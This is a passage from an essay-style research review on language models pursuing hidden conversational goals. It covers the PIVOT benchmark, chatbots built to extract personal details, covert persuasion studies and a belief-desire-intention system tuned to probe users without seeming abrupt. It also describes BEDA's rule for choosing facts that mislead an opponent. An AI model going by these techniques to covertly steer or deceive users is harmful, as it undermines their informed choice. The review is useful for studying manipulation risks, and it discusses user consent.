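Chen and colleagues suggest that the format lets models apply what they learned as agents. It may also change how the model treats the other party. Training has taught the model to please whoever writes the user messages, which is a disadvantage when it is negotiating to buy a television from that person. When the seller's reply arrives as a tool result, the model may treat it more as information to use than as a request to satisfy. That would explain the lower opening offers, but it fits less well with the improvement in emotional support, where a tendency to please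 should help. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only two models with simulated partners.

The model, its goal and its permitted moves were the same in both formats. Whatever the reason it did worse in ordinary chat, it must already have been able to bargain better. A low score in ordinary chat can therefore understate what a model can do, even with thinking mode on.

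Nobody has reported a PIVOT test in the tool format, and pursuing a goal better wouldn't guarantee smoother messages. In the emotional support task, the automatic scorer rated both models less human-like in the tool format than with ordinary thinking (2.63 against 2.70 out of 4 for Qwen, and 2.69 against 2.75 for DeepSeek). These differences are small, but in PIVOT a single message that sounds out of place is enough to fail the chat.

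## Why do models do well at persuasion and at drawing out personal details?

Low scores on PIVOT seem to conflict with experiments in which chatbots successfully pursued their own aims. Small open models have got strangers to reveal their age, job and home country, and leading models have changed people's political views more than champion debaters did.

### Collecting personal details

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 502 people each talked with one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots were built from three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3), each given four styles. In the ordinary style, the chatbot just made conversation. In the other three, it tried to collect personal information by asking directly, by being useful first, or by being socially supportive. Participants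 could talk about anything they liked, and learned the full purpose of the trial only at the end.

Software then counted the personal details in each chat, using 103 categories that ranged from names to financial information. Most people told the ordinary chatbots almost no personal details, and the chatbots using each of the three collecting styles obtained significantly more. The direct and useful-first chatbots obtained the most, with no significant difference between them, and the supportive ones obtained less. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned sensitive details such as their health or income.

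The researchers also gave 50 other people a form that offered a more personalized chat in return for details such as age and city. Only 12 of them (24%) filled in any of it, whereas 39 of the 40 people who used the larger Llama model in its useful-first style disclosed something, as did 40 of the 43 who used it in its supportive style. The researchers picked these two chatbots because they had been especially successful, so the gap for a typical one may be smaller. Zhan and colleagues add that people answered 84% and 88% of these chatbots' personal questions, whereas only 6% of people completed the form. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 6% leaves out anyone who filled in only part of the form, while the chatbots' percentages include answers from people who skipped other questions.

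The trial mostly shows that people answer a chatbot's personal questions. The ordinary chatbots rarely asked any. PIVOT's models were also good at getting answers, with acquisition rates above 80%.

Some models also had trouble sticking to their goal. Mistral usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, but when participants replied with a question, it tended to answer and stop asking. The smaller Llama model is about the same size as Mistral but kept asking, so size alone doesn't explain this. The larger Llama model obtained the most information but sometimes asked several questions at once, and one participant suggested "one at a time maybe?"

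### Why the supportive chatbots felt safer

Zhan and colleagues call the supportive style the most effective, even though it obtained less information than the other two collecting styles. They argue that people answered it more truthfully and saw it as less risky.

The researchers checked some of the answers against the records of the website that had recruited the participants, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a useful-first one, 4 to a supportive one and 3 to an ordinary one. These differences arise partly because people who disclose less have fewer chances to lie. But the supportive chatbots obtained much more personal information than the ordinary ones, with about as many confirmed falsehoods.

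Participants also rated the supportive chatbots as less of a privacy risk than the other chatbots that collected personal details. Ratings of trust, and of whether the questions seemed relevant and justified, did not differ significantly between the supportive and ordinary chatbots. Participants' comments suggest this was because the supportive chatbots had a friendly, empathetic tone and asked questions that followed from what the person was already talking about.

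The other styles often failed at this. One participant asked a useful-first chatbot for advice about changing jobs, and it asked for their name and age when they had expected questions about their skills. Another was talking about their siblings when the chatbot suddenly asked for their contact information, which left them feeling "odd and distracted". PIVOT's raters would probably have called both messages abrupt. People expressed discomfort in about 34% of chats with direct chatbots and 19% of those with useful-first ones. The researchers found no such complaints about the supportive style. However, a few people thought its stories about other people's experiences were inauthentic, and one asked why an AI needed to know personal information.

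The supportive chatbots therefore came closer than the others to what PIVOT requires, but their task was easier. If any personal detail will do, a chatbot can ask about work when the user mentions work, and about family when the user mentions a wedding. In PIVOT, the system must obtain one particular fact, and the researchers chose the topic without regard to that fact.

### Changing people's minds

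*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of chatbots with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a leading AI model, and rated it again. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

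| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models shifted opinion by about 13 points. The 56 debaters included four world champions, had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues and could earn up to £1,000 for doing well. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so the effect isn't limited to simulated donors or survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions, and counted only people who completed every step of signing.

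The models' advantage came mainly from how much information they could deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to the debaters' length and speed, it matched debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI's methods. PIVOT allows only 30 words per message, and the best model there also tied with people. The tasks are too different for this comparison to prove much, but a model can't win in PIVOT by writing more.

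Delivering information doesn't require much steering either. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of a chatbot's approach reduce belief in conspiracy theories. One version had no instruction to persuade and just offered relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the ordinary persuasive version. The effect shrank sharply only when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

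This result matters for PIVOT because it means that a large change in someone's views is weak evidence that a model can pursue a goal. If a chatbot without the goal does just as well, then good answers to whatever the person has just written are enough to produce the change. A model can write those answers one at a time, without preparing a question two messages in advance or working out how to get from fishing to earphones.

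People's own behaviour may also help models persuade them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it.

Chatbots aren't always more persuasive than other methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds in an experiment with 5,267 people and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. Outperforming a human debater in a typed debate is also a narrower achievement than doing so in person.

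### When the aim is hidden

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbot's aim is fairly obvious, because the conversation is about the view the chatbot is meant to change. The aim was less obvious in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden incentive to favour a particular belief, such as that investing more money is generally a good idea even when the risk is high.

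People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. In a small sample of chats, trained annotators rated how far each chatbot had pursued a hidden incentive. Chatbots with one averaged 4.5 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for those without. An LLM judge gave closer ratings, 2.2 and 1.2. GPT-4o, the best model in PIVOT, could therefore keep to a hidden objective with real people over five to ten exchanges. But the user had already brought up the relevant subject, so the chatbot could pursue its aim just by slanting its advice.

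*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) removed that advantage. 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

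Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the large effects found in studies haven't shown up outside them.

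The experiment shows how much of the usual effect depends on the user paying attention to the right subject. It doesn't show what a chatbot could achieve by steering the conversation, because the hidden chatbot waited for an opening instead of creating one. PIVOT's models had to pursue their goal while the user's attention was elsewhere, and they couldn't wait eight weeks for an opening.

### What each study counts as success

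| Study | What the chatbot is after | Link to the topic | Measure of success | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues (PIVOT) | One preset fact | Paired at random | Answer acquired and no abrupt message | Outside raters |
| Zhan and colleagues | Any personal details | Whatever the user brings up | Number of details | Software, with users rating the experience |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy | The policy is the topic | Average change in agreement | Participants |
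| Shen and colleagues | A change of belief | Follows from the advice sought | Change in belief | Participants |
| Kalla | A change of political view | Only when the subject comes up | Average change in attitude | Participants |

A model can fail with many people and still have a high average. Suppose a chatbot irritates two people out of ten so badly that they don't change their minds at all, but moves each of the other eight by 16 points. The average shift is 12.8 points, about what the models achieved against the debaters. The results look more modest when we count individual people. Among those who opposed a proposal at the start, 24% to 34% supported it after talking with a person and 48% after talking with an AI, so the AI still failed to win over about half of them.

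PIVOT's rule would lower the score much further, because a single abrupt message makes the whole chat count as a failure. The same message might hardly affect the average change in opinion, since a person who finds one argument clumsy can still accept the next.

The results probably also depend on who judges the chats, since a rater looking for odd messages is likely to find more of them than someone who wants advice about a job. Outside raters found an abrupt message in at least 78% of each model's chats in PIVOT, whereas participants in the disclosure trial expressed discomfort in only about a third of chats with the direct chatbots. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and people may keep their irritation to themselves.

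These differences explain most of the apparent conflict. Models are good at getting answers to direct questions and at making arguments on a subject the user is already discussing. These experiments show that language models can pursue an aim in conversation, but they don't test whether a model can smoothly bring in an unrelated subject, which PIVOT's models failed to do.

### What users are owed

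A user who doesn't know a chatbot's purpose can't decide whether to help with it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. A chatbot that hides a question about earphones in a conversation about a fishing trip gives the user no reasons to examine. The user reveals a fact about their possessions while thinking they are getting advice about the trip.

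For Shen and colleagues, one mark of manipulation is an aim that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Whether the influence is wrong is a separate question, which depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the result is reversible and how much more power the operator has. A check-up chatbot may help a patient with early dementia, but it does badly on some of the other criteria, since that patient is less able to notice what the chatbot is doing or to remember having agreed to it.

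Making the chatbot smoother adds to the problem. An abrupt question at least warns users that the system is pursuing a goal, and in the disclosure trial some people refused to answer such questions or gave a false name. A system with a perfect PIVOT score would give no such warning. Users' good opinion of a chatbot doesn't protect them either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Automated checks can't yet replace telling users that the system has a goal, since the results of the tools Shen and colleagues tested for spotting manipulative language were at best weakly related to how much people's beliefs changed.

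Being open may not make a persuader much less effective. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, though the results are compatible with a loss of up to 6 points. Labels that identify a message as AI-generated disclose its source rather than its aim. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive the messages were.

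Openness might reduce success much more when the goal is to collect personal information. About three-quarters of the people who saw the form chose to give nothing, although a form differs from a chat in other ways too. If most of the lost answers would come from people who would refuse when given a clear choice, an operator who keeps quiet to get those answers is taking that choice away.

Researchers face the same problem when testing these systems. Sato and colleagues avoided it by giving users invented facts, but they acknowledge that collecting real information may bring other difficulties. They also left the relationship between user and system undefined, although people may tell a familiar companion things they wouldn't tell a stranger.

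Zhan and colleagues needed real disclosures, so they took other precautions. They ran the models on their university's own computers, explained the full purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data. They also chose not to publish the chats, because a career history can identify someone even without a name. Shen and colleagues told participants in advance that they were withholding some details of the study, and asked them not to enter names or addresses.

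*How Far Did They Go?* describes a Reddit experiment run without such consent. Outside researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to debate people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where members invite others to challenge their opinions. Those members had agreed to an argument, but not to being test subjects or to arguing with a machine, and the experiment ended early after an ethical backlash.

The benign uses don't need that much secrecy. A clinic can tell patients that its chatbot will sometimes ask about their health during ordinary conversation, and that a doctor will see the answers, without announcing each question. In some cases the clinic has a good reason to withhold the exact questions. A patient who knows the chatbot will ask what season it is can look it up beforehand, and the answer would no longer help detect dementia. The patient would still know the purpose and could refuse, and the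 clinic could repeat the explanation for people who might forget it. A news chatbot could also say that it is trying to learn which stories someone would like.

Customer research is harder to justify, since the user may get nothing from it. A company could still ask permission or pay for the answers, as it would with a survey.

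## Does a belief-desire-intention design help?

GPT-4o could usually find the user's answer in a finished PIVOT chat, and with some training it could recognize most abrupt messages. But during a chat, nothing required it to do either before replying. A developer can require both checks by writing software that runs them as separate steps around the model. Sato and colleagues built such a system around GPT-4o, and it succeeded in 40% of its chats, compared with 16% for GPT-4o with ordinary instructions. They describe it as a simple belief-desire-intention (BDI) system, after a design much older than language models.

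### Where the design comes from

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires alone can't explain how people act over time. Someone may want both to go fishing and to work in the garden on Saturday. Once they intend to go fishing, they stop comparing the two and start working out where to buy bait. They reconsider only if something changes, such as the weather forecast. People don't have time to rethink everything constantly, and a settled intention gives them something to build further plans on.

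Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) turned this idea into a design for software agents. The agent keeps three separate records:

- Its beliefs are what it takes to be true.
- Its desires are the outcomes it might try to bring about, and they can conflict.
- Its intentions are the desires it has committed to, along with plans for achieving them.

These names are labels for parts of a program, and the design doesn't depend on whether a program can really want anything. The agent runs through the same cycle again and again:

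1. It reads whatever has just happened and updates its beliefs.
2. It works out which desires are worth pursuing, given those beliefs.
3. It commits to one of them by adopting a plan.
4. It takes the next step of the plan.
5. It checks whether the plan still makes sense, and keeps, suspends or replaces it.

A belief-desire-intention agent commits to a plan rather than choosing the best-looking action afresh every time. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes the agent as continuing with its plan unless something triggers a review, such as new evidence or a condition that no longer holds. Reviewing more often makes the agent more responsive but less stable.

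Rao and Georgeff also described three ways an agent could commit to an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it comes to believe that success is impossible, and an open-minded one gives up if it no longer has the goal. PIVOT's ordinary instructions, which told models to keep trying until they got clear answers, come close to blind commitment. A hospital would probably prefer an open-minded chatbot that stops asking about appetite that day if the patient mentions a death in the family.

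Wallis (2022), in *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding*, explains what goes wrong in conversation when a system commits too much or too little. Many phone systems work through a form, and a caller who changes their mind halfway through has to start again. At the other extreme, early chatbots such as ELIZA reacted to each message separately. If someone says "cheese burger" while booking a flight, a human listener will wonder why, but a chatbot of this kind can't tell that the remark is out of place because it has no ongoing task.

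### The three records in a chat

*Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows how the design applies to conversation. In its example, a patient calls a clinic's assistant to ask for test results. The assistant believes, among other things, that the results show a serious condition and that this patient has been emotionally sensitive before. It desires both to keep the patient informed and to prevent needless distress. It commits to having the doctor deliver the news and offers an appointment.

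Walker and colleagues add two more parts to the design, a purpose and guidelines. The assistant's purpose, to promote the patient's well-being, determines which desires it can have. Its guidelines limit how it may pursue them, for instance by forbidding it to deliver sensitive news when no human is involved. In PIVOT, the rule against abruptness serves as a guideline, and the hidden question supplies the desire.

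The fishing chat fits the same scheme:

| Record | When the user says that waiting gets boring | After the user mentions "my pricey stuff" |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user fishes and gets bored; their interest in audio equipment is unknown | The user cares about audio equipment |
| Desires | Learn about audio equipment; keep talking about fishing | Keep talking about fishing |
| Intention | Bring up music, then ask about earphones | Suggest some music for the next trip |

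An ordinary chat keeps no such records. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that you can't permanently change what a language model "believes" just by telling it a fact, as you could with older knowledge-based software. A BDI design keeps facts and plans outside the model and supplies them when needed.

### What 650 chats taught the researchers

Before building their system, Sato and colleagues wanted to know what successful chats had in common. Their first experiment had produced only 13, six of them by people, so they collected 450 more chats from six models, this time with two safeguards. A detector trained on the raters' scores checked each message, and the model rewrote any message it flagged. The model also tried to infer the user's answer after every user message, and once it could, the software removed the instruction to seek that answer.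 Ninety of the new chats succeeded, bringing the total to 103 out of 650.

The researchers sorted the successes by how the system linked the topic to the hidden question. They did the same for 70 abrupt chats that produced an answer.

| Link between topic and question | Example | 103 successes | 70 abrupt chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One can feature the other | Parkour and stamps: parkour designs in a collection | 31 (30%) | 10 (14%) |
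| One is a means to the other | Mountaineering and trains: ways of reaching base camp | 18 (17%) | 10 (14%) |
| They happen together | Indian food and exercise: a workout before a spicy meal | 13 (13%) | 12 (17%) |
| One causes the other | Balloon animals and minimalism: a taste for simple designs | 10 (10%) | 2 (3%) |
| One is the place for the other | Yachts and being American: a voyage to the US | 9 (9%) | 1 (1%) |
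| One can do the other | Gardening and grandchildren: the grandchildren do the weeding | 5 (5%) | 2 (3%) |
| One is needed for the other | Butterflies and raising animals: knowing how they develop | 3 (3%) | 2 (3%) |
| They only have something in common | Tattoo care and morning coffee | 5 (5%) | 15 (21%) |
| No link | Fairy tales and exercise | 9 (9%) | 16 (23%) |

(The gardening example is invented. The others come from the chats.)

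Sato and colleagues kept the first seven kinds of link for their system and dropped the last two. The counts support dropping those two, but they don't show that the other seven are equally good. Links between things that happen together, like fishing and listening to music, were slightly more common in the abrupt chats. Six of the seven kinds also appear fewer than 20 times among the successes, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

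Most of the successful chats in the researchers' sample had no preparatory message, and only three had more than one. In one of the prepared chats, about parks, the system had to find out whether the user was a fan of funk music. She described lunches with friends at a park café, and the system asked whether she ever explored the trails afterwards. She mentioned walking around the lake and cycling with her husband. The system then asked whether she brought music on her rides or walks, and she said she listened to funk when she was alone. The question about trails had nothing to do with music, but it led her to mention activities that the system could connect to music.

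Finally, stating the link openly seemed to help, as in the remark about dropping earphones in the ocean. The researchers found 34 abrupt key questions (questions that immediately led to the user's answer) with no such explanation, and had GPT-4o add one. The trained detector then rated 13 of them (38%) as acceptable. No human raters checked the new versions. The researchers also didn't try adding a different friendly sentence for comparison, so the explanation may have helped because it made the link clear or because it added more words about the topic.

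### How the system chooses a message

Before the chat, the system has GPT-4o write seven draft key questions, one for each kind of link, and give a reason for asking each one. A separate detector, trained to judge such drafts without seeing any conversation, then picks the four that seem least abrupt. The detector isn't very accurate. In a test, it found 60% of the acceptable questions, and 75% of the questions it accepted were acceptable.

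During the chat, three steps follow each user message.

Belief: GPT-4o reads the conversation and predicts the user's answer as yes, no or impossible to guess.

Desire: If the prediction is yes or no, the system stops seeking information and just talks about the topic. Otherwise it keeps trying.

In the intention part of the design, the system chooses its next message from four groups of candidates. The first is key questions, which are the prepared drafts reworded to fit the conversation. The second is preparatory messages, each of which leads up to one of the drafts. The third is an ordinary message that GPT-4o writes with the plain PIVOT instructions, and the fourth is a safe message from a version of GPT-4o given only the topic.

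To choose between them, the trained abruptness detector estimates p(c), the probability that candidate c would get the top score of 3 for not being abrupt. A candidate passes if

p(c) > 0.5.

If any key question passes, the system sends the one with the highest p(c). If none does, it looks for a preparatory message that passes, then tries the ordinary candidate, then the safe one. If the safe candidate also fails, GPT-4o rewrites it.

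The order of the groups matters more than the scores. The system chooses a key question that barely passes at 0.51 over a preparatory message at 0.95, so it asks as soon as it has an acceptable way to do so.

### One turn by hand

Suppose this system were having the chat about parks, and the user had just written about walking around the lake and cycling with her husband. The candidates and probabilities below are made up, but the procedure is the one Sato and colleagues describe.

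GPT-4o first tries to predict whether she likes funk. She hasn't mentioned music, so the prediction is "impossible to guess" and the system keeps seeking the answer. It then has these candidates:

| Candidate | Wording | p(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Key question (place) | Lovely! Some parks hold summer concerts, from brass bands to funk. What kind of music would tempt you to go? | 0.71 |
| Key question (together) | Cycling sounds fun! Some riders choose funk because the beat suits pedalling. What would you listen to? | 0.64 |
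| Key question (means) | Some people play funk to get moving before a long walk. Would that work for you? | 0.38 |
| Key question (features) | Some parks have statues of musicians. Which funk star would you put by the lake? | 0.22 |
| Best preparatory message | That sounds relaxing! Do you prefer a quiet park or a lively one? | 0.93 |
| Ordinary | Cycling in parks is fantastic! Do you ever bring music along? | 0.86 |
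| Safe | A walk round the lake sounds perfect with a baby. Are there ducks? | 0.97 |

Two key questions pass, so the system sends the one about concerts, even though three candidates that aren't key questions have higher scores. If the two had scored 0.45 and 0.40, the system would have asked whether she prefers a quiet park or a lively one, then tried again after her reply.

Suppose she answers that she'd go to hear a good funk band. GPT-4o predicts "yes", and from then on the system talks only about parks. But she might instead reply that she'd go for anything with a good beat, which suggests that she might like funk but doesn't confirm it. If GPT-4o still predicts "yes", the system stops asking, and the raters may later find that it never got an answer.

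### Cleaner chats, fewer answers

Sato and colleagues compared their system with GPT-4o under two sets of instructions. One was the plain PIVOT prompt, and the other added everything they had learned from the successful chats, including the seven links and instructions to give a reason for asking, use a preparatory message, and stop once the answer was known. For each setup, they ran 50 chats with people, on topics and facts that didn't appear in the earlier data.

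| System | Answer acquired | No abrupt message | Both (success) | Clean share of chats with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37 (74%) | 19 (38%) | 8 (16%) | 22% |
| Prompt with all the insights | 46 (92%) | 11 (22%) | 9 (18%) | 20% |
| BDI-based system | 25 (50%) | 41 (82%) | 20 (40%) | 80% |

The improvement is probably real. The 95% interval for 20 successes in 50 chats runs from about 28% to 54%, and a gap as large as the one between 20 and nine successes would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

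Of the 25 chats in which the BDI-based system got an answer, it got it cleanly in 20. The plain prompt did so in eight of 37 such chats and the longer prompt in nine of 46. Part of this difference may arise because a cautious system gets its answers mostly in easier chats, where the question fits the topic well. That can't explain all of it, since the BDI-based system also got more than twice as many clean answers in total as either prompt.

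The trade-off was that the system failed to get the answer in half of its chats, although it sent no abrupt messages in 21 of those 25 chats. This may be a good trade-off for daily check-ups, since the system can ask about the patient's appetite again the next day, whereas a patient who finds the chats irritating may stop having them. A company that talks to each customer only once would miss half of the answers it wanted.

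The longer prompt, which told GPT-4o how successful chats worked, made it better at getting answers but probably no smoother, and barely changed the success rate. The prompt included advice to stop asking, but nothing made GPT-4o check each message against the advice before sending it.

### Why the system missed so many answers

Sato and colleagues attribute the missed answers to a shortage of acceptable key questions. The system prepared key questions on 130 turns, and the detector rejected all of the questions on 36% of those turns. The shortage is clearly part of the problem, but their figures also suggest another cause.

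The system speaks eight times in each chat after its opening line. The raters found no answer in 25 of the 50 chats. If the system had kept seeking one to the end of those 25, it would have prepared key questions on 200 turns (25 × 8), but the total for all 50 chats was only 130. Unless the system had a stopping rule that the paper doesn't describe, it must have stopped early in at least nine of the 25, and probably in more, since the other chats account for some of the 130 turns. It apparently recorded that it had the answer when the raters thought it didn't.

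The 88% agreement between GPT-4o and the raters doesn't rule out such mistakes. The BDI-based system runs the check after every user message, and a single mistake ends the search. If the check were wrong 10% of the time when the conversation contained no answer, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in eight checks would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

The wording of the key questions may add to the problem. When GPT-4o drafts them, it is told that words from the hidden question can easily sound abrupt and that it may leave them out. A question about park concerts sounds more natural than one about funk, but the reply is more likely to be ambiguous. At least one key question passed on 64% of the 130 turns, so the system should have sent about 83. It got 25 answers from them. Many of the key questions that sounded smooth enough to send were evidently too indirect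 to settle anything.

If this is right, better key questions would solve only part of the problem. The developers could also make the belief check stricter, for example by requiring a clear answer instead of a tentative guess, or by repeating the check before giving up the search.

### How much credit does BDI deserve?

The system differs from the plain prompt in at least four ways. It checks whether it has the answer, uses a detector trained on human ratings, prepares links in advance, and chooses from about ten candidates instead of sending the first thing it writes. No experiment removed these one at a time, so the 40% can only be attributed to the system as a whole.

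The 450 chats collected earlier allow a rough comparison. In 50 of them, GPT-4o had the answer check, a trained detector and a chance to rewrite flagged messages, but no prepared links or list of candidates. It got the answer in 38% of those chats, had no abrupt message in 44%, and did both in 10%. That 10% isn't directly comparable with the later system's 40%, because the grading was stricter (each message had to satisfy both a human rater and the detector) and language models had invented most of the topics and facts. Still, it doesn't suggest that checking for the answer and rewriting bad messages is enough. Other models did better with the same safeguards, up to 27% for Claude 3 Opus.

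That points to the candidates and the detector working together. An earlier calculation, which assumed that most small talk is fine, put GPT-4o's chance of wording a probe acceptably at about 24%. With four independent attempts at that rate, at least one would be acceptable

1 − 0.76⁴ ≈ 67% of the time.

The BDI-based system found an acceptable key question on 64% of turns. It could have done this well even if its prepared questions were no better than GPT-4o's usual ones, because it had four tries and a good filter. The match between this explanation and the 64% figure is partly luck, since the tries aren't independent and the detector isn't a human rater. A fair test would give GPT-4o the plain prompt, have it write ten replies each time and let the detector choose. If that also succeeded in about 40% of chats, the belief and desire steps would have added very little.

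It's also debatable whether the system has intentions in Bratman's sense. Its "intention" is a choice of one message. After it sends a message preparing for a question about concerts, nothing in the published description commits it to asking that question next. It scores all the candidates again, and a question about cycling may score highest. The drafts written before the chat resemble a stock of plans, but the system never adopts one and follows it. Sato and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that an unexpected reply to a preparatory message could make the key question harder to ask.

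The paper's explanation for the design changed between versions. The April 2025 version argued that language models plan poorly and that BDI systems help with planning. The November version argues instead that models struggle to meet several requirements at once when they write a reply in one go, so it helps to split the reply into stages that each deal with one requirement. The second explanation fits the results better because the system hardly plans.

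### BEDA and the value of correct beliefs

*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of the belief step, on a different task. A network much smaller than the language model reads the conversation and estimates, for each fact on a fixed list, how likely it is that the fact is true and that the other party knows it. The system uses these estimates to limit what the language model may talk about. The language model needs no extra training.

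The rule depends on the kind of move. To mislead or outmanoeuvre someone, the system picks a fact E that it is confident about and that the other party probably doesn't know:

P(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P(the other party doesn't know E) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.1, both probabilities must be at least 90%. To cooperate, the system picks a fact that both sides probably know, so the second condition becomes P(the other party knows E) ≥ 1 − ε. The language model then writes a message based on the chosen fact.

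In one game, a homeowner tries to stop a burglar from finding a Rolex, which is in a resin container next to a Tupperware box. The burglar doesn't know that a noise is coming from the resin container. The homeowner mentions the noise to make that container seem suspicious and recommends the box, which the burglar chooses. Language models played both parts. The table shows how often the burglar chose wrongly under each method.

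| Homeowner's model | No beliefs | Random beliefs | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3% | 41.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Average | 56.9% | 58.8% | 68.3% |

The middle column is the kind of control that the PIVOT experiment lacks, with the same machinery but a belief record filled at random. Random beliefs raised the average by about two points. Estimated beliefs, which were correct about 89% of the time in this game, raised it by more than eleven, so most of the gain came from having the right beliefs. Having the models reason in writing before each message lowered success for five of the seven.

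The results were less consistent in a cooperative game where two players compare lists to find the one friend they share. BEDA raised the average success rate of five models by 9.3 points, but most of that came from GPT-3.5, which rose from 10.7% to 41.1%. The other four gained four points on average, although Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse than with no beliefs. Giving GPT-4o mini random beliefs cut its success rate from 68.8% to 33.3%. A system that acts on a wrong record can do much worse than one with no record, and a PIVOT system runs the same risk when it wrongly concludes that it has its answer.

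BEDA also did better than MindDial, an earlier system that puts all the estimated beliefs in the prompt without restricting how the model uses them. With GPT-4, BEDA succeeded in 82.5% of the friend games and MindDial in 76.0%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-4 alone. PIVOT's longer prompt failed in much the same way. In both studies, giving the model useful information helped less than using that information to restrict what it could send.

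These games are very different from a chat about fishing. The researchers supplied the full list of facts, which a real conversation doesn't provide. In a negotiation over camping supplies, where preferences were harder to infer, the estimates were correct only 74% of the time, although BEDA still reached better deals on average than the alternatives. The models were also weak or old by late 2026 standards. BEDA tests only the belief step, since the task fixes in advance whether the system should mislead or cooperate.

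### Designs without success rates

Most other work describes how to build such systems and doesn't measure whether they reach their goals. Walker and colleagues use Conv-BDI to classify existing chatbots, from a 2006 system that tracked the user's likely goals to recent ones that consist mainly of a long prompt. They say that experiments with live conversations are still needed.

*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) divides the work most strictly, leaving every decision to a traditional BDI program and using a language model only as an interpreter. The model translates the user's sentence into a formal message for the program, then translates the program's reply into ordinary language. In the demonstration, a user asks an agent called Giacomo to build a house, and Giacomo holds an auction among building companies. Gatti and colleagues warn that the translations can be wrong, and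 they report no success rates. They contrast ChatBDI with NatBDI, a 2024 system that uses language models and reinforcement learning to help the agent reason. They describe NatBDI as meant for developers rather than users.

Such a program follows its plans reliably, but somebody has to write them, and conversations rarely stay within them. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes Lilobot, a simulated child with whom helpline volunteers practise. When a volunteer asks how something makes the child feel, Lilobot recognizes the type of question and strengthens its belief that the volunteer can be trusted. If it doesn't recognize the question, it uses a stock sentence based on its current desire, such as wanting the volunteer to call its school. The researchers wanted to add a language model for these cases. A system with a hidden objective would need one even more, because a stock sentence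 about earphones in the middle of an unrelated exchange would sound abrupt.

Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, tried to put beliefs, desires and intentions inside the language model. They adjusted the internal activity of two small Llama 3 models to better represent the speakers' states of mind. Stronger language models, acting as judges, preferred the adjusted models' replies in 67% and 63% of comparisons. The judges looked for replies that resembled what a person had written at that point, so the result doesn't show that the models became better at reaching a goal. This approach also gives up one of the main attractions of BDI, a record where a developer can read what the system has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) found that intentions learned by neural networks mostly stay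 implicit.

### Is reading intentions the wrong basis for conversation?

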